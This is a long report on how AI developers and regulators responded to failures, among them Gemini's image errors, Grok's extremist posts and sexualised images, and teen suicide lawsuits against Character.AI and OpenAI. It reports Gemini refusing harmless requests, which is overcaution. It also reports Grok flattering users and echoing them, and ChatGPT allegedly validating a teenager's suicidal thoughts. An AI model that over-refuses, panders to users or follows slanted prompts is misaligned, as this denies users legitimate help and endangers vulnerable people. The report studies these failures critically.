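
According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, OpenAI wanted to show that laboratories can work together, and Anthropic wanted to improve the methods for such tests. Neither company presented the exercise as a reaction to a failure.

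Of the developers' joint efforts in these years, this most resembled an INPO inspection. It also covered sycophancy, a problem of ordinary conversation that the Forum's agreement leaves out. But only two companies took part, they had not agreed on a pass mark, and the models were already on sale, so a bad result could not delay a release.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for telling coding agents how a software project works, and the payments company Block contributed an open-source agent called goose. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also backed the foundation.

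The companies had a commercial reason to share these technical standards, because customers want one company's agent to work with another's software. The standards help an agent find and use a tool, but they don't specify which tasks an agent should refuse or who must step in if it does something harmful.

### How the agreements do on the five tests

| Agreement | Same written standard? | Prompted by a failure? | Outside check? | Consequence for a breach? | Running a year later? |
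|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Yes, but vague | No specific one | No | No | On paper |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes, but each company sets its own thresholds | No | No | No | Yes |
| Forum's sharing agreement, 2025 | Yes, for sharing only | No | None known | None known | Yes |
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests, 2025 | No | No | Yes, by a rival | No | Unknown |
| Agentic AI Foundation, 2025 | Yes, but technical | No | Not for safety | Not for safety | First anniversary in December 2026 |

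Researchers such as Wang and Stelling examined the two government pledges, but this doesn't count as an outside check because the companies gave them no right to see internal records and no role in enforcement.

The column on failures may look harsh, since acting before an accident is better than waiting for one. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had done its work "in anticipation of the AI capabilities we see today". The Forum is therefore a fair test of Trout's view that the industry could organise itself before it had an accident like Three Mile Island. In its first three years it got six competitors to exchange sensitive information, which is more than nuclear utilities managed before 1979, but it did not get them to accept inspections or penalties. In September 2026, according to press reports, three of its members were planning a separate body, SAFA, to set standards.

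## Gemini's images of people, February 2024

At the start of February 2024, Google gave Gemini, its chatbot until recently called Bard, the ability to draw people. Within three weeks, users were posting its pictures of America's founders as Black men, a woman as Pope and a Nazi-era German soldier with dark skin. Gemini also refused many requests for pictures of white people, and conservative commentators accused Google of bias against white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reported on 22 February that Google had stopped the feature.

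Users complained about Gemini's written answers too. When one user asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, it replied that this was difficult to say. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had a rival chatbot, shared a screenshot of the reply. Google appears to have fixed the answer soon afterwards, according to MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024).

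### Google's explanation

The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published the company's account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He explained that Google had adjusted the feature to avoid the known failings of earlier image generators, and that it wanted someone who asked for a picture of football players to get a range of people. Image models learn from collections in which most of the people may be white and most of the doctors male, so without correction they tend to reproduce that pattern.

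Raghavan gave two causes for the failure. The adjustment did not account for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model also became much more cautious over time than Google intended, so it treated harmless requests as sensitive and refused them.

This explains the images of soldiers well but the refusals less well. A model that was too cautious in general should have refused to draw all kinds of people, yet the complaints were mostly about refusals to draw white people. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group, but he didn't explain why the refusals were uneven or why testing before the launch had missed them.

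Google staff had deliberately added to Gemini a safeguard against one kind of bias, and it produced another. With Sydney, by contrast, nobody at Microsoft had wanted the chatbot to declare its love to a journalist.

### The repair and the share price

On 27 February Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses were "completely unacceptable" and that Google "got it wrong". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. These measures were all internal to Google, which planned to bring the feature back within weeks.

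Gemini resumed generating images of people after six months, on 28 August according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Paying subscribers got the feature first, in English, on a new image model called Imagen 3. 9to5Google's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* describes its later spread to everyone else. In *New in Gemini*, Google credited technical improvements, better test sets, red-teaming and "clear product principles", but gave no test results. Gemini also refused to make photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, which probably removed some of the hardest cases, such as George Washington.

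Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4.5 percent to $138.75 on Monday 26 February, cutting its market value by about $70 billion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Google's Image Generation AI's Absurd Response "Nazi Army = Asian Race"*. FOX Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* put the fall since the pause at 5.4 percent, or $96.9 billion. Over the same days, the S&P 500 lost 0.3 percent and the Nasdaq Composite 0.6 percent.

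The fall was specific to Alphabet, but it is weak evidence that investors were reacting to the pictures. The worst day came two trading days after the pause, when the story was already widely known, and the price only fell back to about its early January level. Investors may have worried less about bias than about whether Google could compete in AI. There is also little sign that they blamed the industry, because the two indexes, which include Microsoft and other AI companies, barely moved.

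### What a correct picture would have been

Nobody defended Gemini's images of Nazi soldiers. It is harder to decide what the model should draw when a user asks for "a doctor" without describing the person. The images could match the profession in the user's country or in the world as a whole, or they could be deliberately varied. Someone has to choose among these, and better historical knowledge doesn't settle the choice. Google apologised for ignoring context but still defended variety as the default for general requests.

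Political answers raise the same difficulty, and the suspicion of bias extended well beyond Google. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious subjects. Perceived slant isn't the same as measured slant, but the finding suggests that Google's rivals shared its reputation problem and so had a reason to settle on a shared definition.

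### Each company's own rules

OpenAI was the first to write down its position, in the Model Spec, a May 2024 document on how its models should behave. Its defaults included "Assume an objective point of view". In January 2025 OpenAI removed a line saying that models should be "politically unbiased by default" from a separate policy paper. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025) quotes a spokesperson who said the aim was to "streamline" the paper and pointed to the Model Spec as still in force.

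A month later OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec around what it called intellectual freedom. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) said that models should discuss any idea without promoting an agenda, as long as they caused no significant harm. OpenAI also gave up its copyright in the document, so any competitor could adopt it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledged that models often work in areas with no answer everyone can agree on. Objectivity is the default there, but users can override it with an explicit instruction.

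OpenAI and Anthropic then each built a test of political bias. They published the tests five weeks apart, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) and *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025).

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | About 500: 100 topics, each asked from five political angles | 1,350 pairs, each making the same kind of request from opposing sides |
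| What counts against a model | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving its own opinions, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals | Unequal help for the two sides; refusals and missing counterarguments scored separately |
| Grader | OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with other models as a check |
| Models tested | OpenAI's own | Anthropic's and four competitors' |

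The two tests can give different results. A chatbot that cheered on left-wing and right-wing users with equal enthusiasm could do well on Anthropic's main measure, which compares the answers given to each side, and badly on OpenAI's, which penalises a model for amplifying what the user already thinks. Both tests cover only text, so neither would have caught the problem with Gemini's images of soldiers.

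OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of bias. Strongly worded liberal prompts biased its models' answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

On Anthropic's main measure, the scores were 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. The comparison somewhat favours Claude, because Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed and ran GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt. Anthropic disclosed this and said that system prompts can noticeably change the results. Its choice of grader matters less than one might expect, because GPT-5 agreed with Claude's judgements of even-handedness 92 percent of the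 time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 percent.

Meta and xAI both promoted their models as neutral. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it was trying to correct this, but Llama 4 came last in Anthropic's ranking. Musk presented Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, so Google's embarrassment helped xAI's marketing.

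The companies do not appear to have adopted a shared measure of political bias. Anthropic wrote that there was "no agreed-upon definition" of it, released its test for anyone to use and invited other developers to help create a common standard. OpenAI also said it hoped to support shared definitions. More than a year later, each company still has its own test, and the Frontier Model Forum has published no guidance on the subject.

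### A purchasing rule from Washington

After Pichai's memo, Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, wrote to Google to ask whether it would commit to putting factual accuracy ahead of ideological viewpoints when training its models.

The larger response came 17 months after the pause, on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). His first example, which didn't name Google, was a "major AI model" that had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion),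 and its developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order covers only what the government buys, and Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate models on the private market. But he took a side in it on the question the companies had left open. Its definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", which could describe the variety Google still defended for a picture of football players. It also lists unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological concepts, although many scholars treat them as research subjects.

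On 11 December, the budget director, Russell Vought, sent agencies the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which should explain how to recognise a neutral model. Vought set no score and no standard test. Vendors must supply documents such as a usage policy and a summary of how the model works, along with a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for the system prompt and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought suggested pairs of political prompts as one test method, much like Anthropic's. A vendor can therefore still define neutrality for itself, as long as it provides the required information.

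The guidance applies in full to language models, but agencies need only draw on it "where practicable" when they buy image generators, the kind of product that caused the trouble.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its contracting staff in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, was still revising its proposed clause in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), written for a law firm's clients, compares the drafts. The March draft would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model complied with the principles. The June draft would require them to ensure it.

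*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of that draft, including its neutrality principles. GSA then softened the clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported on 1 October that the final version asks for "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual and objective, and no longer bans building in partisan judgements. But the government kept the right to run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

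GSA's clause took effect on 19 October. The next day, a Pentagon official sent out contract templates that keep the original principles. The official also told staff that they must comply with the White House's directives (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Military buyers may adapt the wording to each purchase, so companies face more than one version of the rule even within the government.

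### Neutrality and the five tests

The pictures clearly prompted Google's own fix, but no competitor adopted it, no outsider checked it, and Google set no penalty for repeating the failure. It is unclear whether the August 2024 product principles still apply.

The developers' written rules and tests are not a joint standard because each company wrote its own. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic presented its test as a response to Gemini. Anthropic had been training Claude to avoid partisan stances since early 2024, and Fortune (2025) linked the release of Anthropic's test to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic also scored its competitors, which is a kind of outside check, but they had not agreed to it and a low score had no consequence for them beyond some embarrassment.

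The purchasing rule does better on checking and consequences. The government can test a model itself, and if a vendor won't correct a violation, it can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. GSA caps that charge at 25 percent of the affected order. The executive order also cites Gemini's pictures, though only as one of several examples, and a different president was in office when they appeared. The rule fails the first test because a customer imposed it on competing developers, who didn't adopt it together. The executive order has lasted 16 months, but Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

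## Grok's antisemitic posts and sexualised images, 2025 to 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok, his alternative to "woke" chatbots, in late 2023 and bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025. Anyone on X can question Grok by mentioning its account in a post. Grok replies in public, so its worst answers were visible immediately, whereas only Kevin Roose saw Sydney declare its love until he published the conversation.

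### "White genocide", May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects, including baseball salaries. The phrase refers to the claim that white farmers there are being killed in an organised campaign. A South African court had rejected the claim in February, but Musk, who grew up in the country, had often repeated it.

Two days later xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt in the early hours of 14 May. According to the company's statement, which IT-Online reprinted, the change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated xAI's own policies. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) pointed out that xAI had given much the same explanation in February. That time, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk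 or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

xAI was probably right that an added instruction caused the replies, since that would explain why Grok raised white genocide everywhere at once and why it stopped within hours. But according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, xAI did not disclose who had made the change or how. Grok told users it had been instructed to "accept the narrative" as real, though chatbots often make things up about themselves. Around the same time, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and xAI did not immediately say whether the same change was responsible. Nobody appears to have published a count of the white genocide replies.

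xAI promised extra checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and round-the-clock monitoring of Grok's answers. It also published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. Anthropic had published Claude's system prompts since August 2024, but OpenAI and Google kept theirs private, and neither is known to have changed its practice because of Grok.

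The best-known reaction from a rival came from Sam Altman, who was already fighting Musk in court, and it was more a jab than a demand. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reported that Altman said he expected a full and transparent explanation from xAI.

### Praise for Hitler, July 2025

Over the Fourth of July weekend, xAI updated Grok's published prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the new version told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, when a user asked who could best deal with "anti-white hate", Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." It then recommended rounding people up and putting them in camps. *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (Maginative, 2025) also describes posts in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler", after a character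 in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*.

xAI froze Grok's account that Tuesday and restored it on Saturday, according to Dataconomy (2025). In a long apology, the company said an update had reactivated "deprecated code", meaning old code that it should no longer have been using. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported, xAI said this had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. The old instructions told Grok to "tell it like it is" and to match the tone of the post it was answering. By xAI's account they were active for 16 hours, and the language model itself was not at fault. Musk gave a shorter version, saying that Grok had been too eager to please.

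This explains why Grok joined in when users baited it. The role of the "politically incorrect" line is less clear, because xAI deleted it on the day of the posts but later blamed the older instructions. Both may have contributed. Czopek also thought that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed. xAI partly agreed, since it blamed the influence of users' posts, but it said the underlying model was not at fault.

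The May reforms did only a little good when the July posts appeared. Because the prompt was public, journalists could find and quote the new line within days. But xAI blamed different instructions, so reading the public prompt would not have been enough to predict the failure. The extra checks were meant to stop rogue employees, but this time xAI had made the change itself. The promised monitoring did not prevent 16 hours of exposure.

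As in May, no one has published a count of the offensive posts. The evidence is screenshots, which show what Grok wrote but not how often.

### Rivals criticise xAI

On 9 July, the day after the Hitler posts, xAI released a new model, Grok 4. The company did not publish a system card, the document describing a developer's safety tests on a model and their results. Researchers at two competitors objected publicly.

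Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor, but he called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless" and said it broke with other major developers' practice. Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said they at least tested models for safety beforehand and documented the results.

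Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, the complaint was more about secrecy than neglect. Rivals had also fallen short on disclosure. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available.

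Barak and Marks spoke for themselves, and neither of their companies followed up with a formal complaint or proposed a common rule. The White House commitments of 2023 included publishing a report on each new model, but xAI had never signed them. It had signed the Seoul commitments and published a draft safety framework in February 2025, but it missed its own May deadline for the final version.

xAI did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which is not known to have acted over Grok. The forum's information-sharing agreement did not cover offensive speech. xAI later joined its rivals in the White House accord of September 2026.

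The criticism may have had some effect on xAI, which published a model card for Grok 4 and a revised safety framework on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. European law is another possible reason. At the end of July, xAI had agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to send regulators a safety report on each new model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed too. A shared rule with an outside check is much stronger than two researchers' posts, but it was not a response to Grok, because experts appointed by the EU had been drafting the code since 2024.

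The American government kept buying from xAI. On 14 July, six days after the Hitler posts, the Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google and xAI. It had given OpenAI a similar contract in June. The department had presumably chosen the companies before the posts appeared, but it could have held back the announcement. Nine days later President Trump signed his order against "woke AI", and none of its examples resembled what Grok had posted that month.

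### Sexualised images, December 2025 to January 2026

In December 2025 X let all its users generate and edit images with Grok. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok would post the result publicly. Many users did this to women, and some did it to children.

Three groups tried to measure how common such images were:

- AI Forensics, a European research group, studied 50,000 tweets from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026), 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of the people depicted, 81 percent presented as women and 2 percent looked 18 or younger. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages.
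- The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reported.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised. Scaling up gives about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

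CCDH's least certain figure is its estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children. It is based on roughly 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could move the estimate by a fifth in either direction. The low end of that range would still be close to 19,000 images in 11 days. CCDH also had to judge from each picture whether the person was a child.

The larger totals count images rather than victims. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, and could not tell who had consented. Some of the people may have been invented, and some users may have altered pictures of themselves. But many victims were identifiable. heise online's *Analyses* lists Taylor Swift and Kamala Harris among the people CCDH recognised and mentions a student whose altered selfie was still visible days later.

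### Misuse or design

After Virginia and Oregon sued over the images in November 2026, xAI, by then part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), said that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the image tool and that it had promptly tightened its protections. It did not blame a prompt, as it had before. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes the statement.

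Jay Jones, Virginia's attorney general, argues in his lawsuit that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". According to the complaint, the company removed industry-standard protections and advertised a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity because it wanted more users for a product that lagged behind its rivals. No court has yet tested these allegations.

Two pieces of evidence support the states. First, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites press reports of internal documents showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Second, a short request in plain English was often enough to misuse the tool, which makes the company's account less convincing.

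In December 2025 Wired reported that some users had used Gemini and ChatGPT to alter photographs of clothed women to show them in bikinis. But those chatbots did not automatically post the results beneath the victim's photograph, and nobody has reported anything like 3 million such images from them.

### How well the fix worked

On 8 and 9 January, X limited image requests on its platform to paying subscribers. The British government criticised this for making the creation of unlawful images a premium service. On 14 January, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Briefly's *Ofcom continues X probe despite Grok 'nudify' fix* describes a further block, in some countries only, on generating images of people in bikinis or underwear.

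The worst period on X lasted about three weeks, but the problem continued for longer elsewhere. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed real people in images after the block on X. In June 2026 Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) on the Grok website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that the victims included celebrities and an American politician, and that guides to getting round the restrictions were publicly available. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) noted that Grok had produced sexualised images of people in Reuters tests even after the user said that those people had not consented.

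### The child-safety principles of April 2024

Several of xAI's competitors had already agreed to a written standard on part of the problem when the images appeared. On 23 April 2024, Thorn, a non-profit that builds tools against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that works on technology's effects on society, announced principles called Safety by Design. xAI was not among the first signatories, which were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI.

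The principles follow a model through its life:

1. **Development.** Companies should remove child sexual abuse material from their training data and report it to the authorities. They should keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content, because a model that learns from both can combine them. They should also test whether a model can produce abuse images, and make its output traceable.
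2. **Deployment.** Companies should assess a model for child-safety risks before releasing it, and build in ways to prevent, detect and report abuse.
3. **Maintenance.** Companies should keep abuse material off their platforms, fund research, and remove services built to "nudify" children from their platforms and search results.

Parts of the standard fit the Grok case well. A company that followed it would have tested the image editor with photographs of children before releasing it to everyone on X. But signing would not have guaranteed this, because the principles provide for no inspections or penalties. Signatories agreed to publish updates on their progress, so outsiders depend largely on what each company chooses to report.

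The principles also cover only children. CCDH estimated that fewer than 1 in 100 of Grok's sexualised images showed a child, so nearly all of the images would have fallen outside the principles. In a second pledge, which did cover adults, Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI told the White House in September 2024 that they would guard their training data against image-based sexual abuse and, where appropriate, remove nude images from it. xAI did not join that pledge either.

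The principles also do not cover what signatories should do about a competitor that ignores them. Campaigners called for Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Google had promised to remove services built to make abuse images of children, but Grok is a general chatbot that some people used to make them, so the promise did not clearly apply. No signatory is known to have invoked the principles against xAI or proposed extending them to cover adults.

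In June 2025, six months before the sexualised images appeared, Thorn told NBC News that it had ended its contract to help X detect child abuse material because X had stopped paying its invoices. X said it was moving to its own technology.

### What governments did

The quickest sanctions came from Asia. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia followed a day later. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia did so conditionally at the start of February, after the company had added safeguards. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also links the end of some bans to new safety measures. The blocks may have sped up the fix of 14 January, but British and American officials were also pressing X that week, so it is hard to say whose pressure led to it.

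Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom (2026) called X's changes "a welcome development" but is still investigating whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content and protected users from it. Ofcom has also said it cannot investigate images made in the separate Grok app because of how the Act treats chatbots.

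On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. It set aside its questions about protecting children from pornography because X had corrected a fault Ofcom had found, not directly related to Grok, that sometimes let unverified accounts see pornography. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) lists the case as open, with no provisional finding. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases ask a court to block the site.

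On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks they create. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The case was still pending on 3 December. She argues that if regulators can't act firmly when the illegality is this clear, they will struggle with disputed harms such as disinformation.

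**California and other states.** Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing the images. CalMatters (2026) reported that he relied partly on a deepfake pornography law that had taken effect two weeks earlier. In February, according to BusinessWorld, Bonta told Reuters that xAI had deflected responsibility and that his office was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped. No outcome is known.

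Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Barmann (2026) noted in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* that the suits came ten months after the uproar. Clubic reported that SpaceX had already warned investors in its stock market listing documents, putting its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

An EU ban on AI "nudification" also took effect on 2 December 2026, as an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of identifiable people made without their explicit consent, as well as AI-made child sexual abuse material. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The ban extends beyond specialist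 apps. Providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as systems that detect abuse, before they put an AI system on the European market (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification has barely begun. A day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular such websites were still accessible in the EU.

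### Three failures, five tests

| Response | Same written standard? | Prompted by the failure? | Outside check? | Consequence for a breach? | Running a year later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompts and new checks, May 2025 | No | Yes | Partly: anyone can read the prompts | No | Unclear |
| Rewritten instructions, July 2025 | No | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Limits on images, January 2026 | No | Yes | Yes, by regulators | Possible fines | First anniversary in January 2026 + 1 year |
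| Child-safety principles, April 2024 | Yes | No, they came first | Weak | No | Yes, on paper |

No competitor adopted any of xAI's three fixes, so all three fail the first test. The published prompts came closest to something rivals could copy and, unlike Microsoft's turn limits, allowed some public inspection. But xAI could still change the prompt at any time, as it did in July.

The principles predate Grok's images by 20 months, so they were not a response to them. They may have been prompted by Stanford researchers' discovery, in December 2023, of child abuse images in a large public dataset that developers used to train image models. Grok's images did not lead the signatories to add an inspector, a penalty or protection for adults.

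Regulators supplied the outside checks and possible penalties that the industry had not, but they were slow. Eleven months after the images appeared, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had reached a finding. The EU's ban binds every provider that sells in Europe, whether or not it would have signed a pledge, and xAI's record of staying out of its rivals' agreements is a good argument for such a ban.

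## Teenage suicides linked to chatbots, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued a chatbot company over the death of her son, and other American families soon sued too. Their accusations were far more serious than any made over Sydney or Gemini's pictures. The companies responded with similar safeguards for teenagers, but adopted them separately.

### Sewell Setzer III and Character.AI

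Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users chat with AI characters, many of them taken from fiction. Two former Google engineers founded Character Technologies, the company behind the app. On 22 October 2024, Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet, alleging that defects in the app had caused his death.

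*ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) reviews the court files for this case and related ones. The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of Garcia's claims, and that the law on defective products did not apply because the app was not a product. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in the company and providing it with services did not make Google responsible.

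In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The ruling worried other developers because a free-speech defence would have protected them too.

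At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case, and this suit never got further. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and on 15 October the plaintiffs dropped the suit for good. The terms are not on the court docket. Three other family suits against the company ended the same way that month, and one plaintiff's filing describes a "global settlement" with numerous claimants.

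Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. In *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, Harrison Dupré (2026) mentions serious revenue problems as well as the lawsuits, so the lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but OpenAI did not end the conversations. The family later also alleged that, before he died, OpenAI had loosened its rules on discussing suicide.

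OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. It said that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards.

The family and OpenAI could both be right about the messages, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows longer. Microsoft had given nearly the same explanation for Sydney's behavior in February 2023.

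No verdict or settlement in the Raine case is known.

### The later suits

Some later cases concern earlier deaths. *SB 1119* (2026), a California legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists 13-year-old Juliana Peralta of Colorado, who died in November 2023, three months before Sewell. Her family sued Character.AI in September 2025, alleging that its chatbots had manipulated and isolated her, and later settled. Two Texas families had sued in December 2024. One family alleged that chatbots had encouraged their autistic teenage son to harm himself and turned him against his parents. That suit also ended in October 2026, without a ruling on whether the allegations were true.

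In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI at once. One concerned a 17-year-old in Georgia who had confided in ChatGPT, and another concerned a 23-year-old in Texas. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death.

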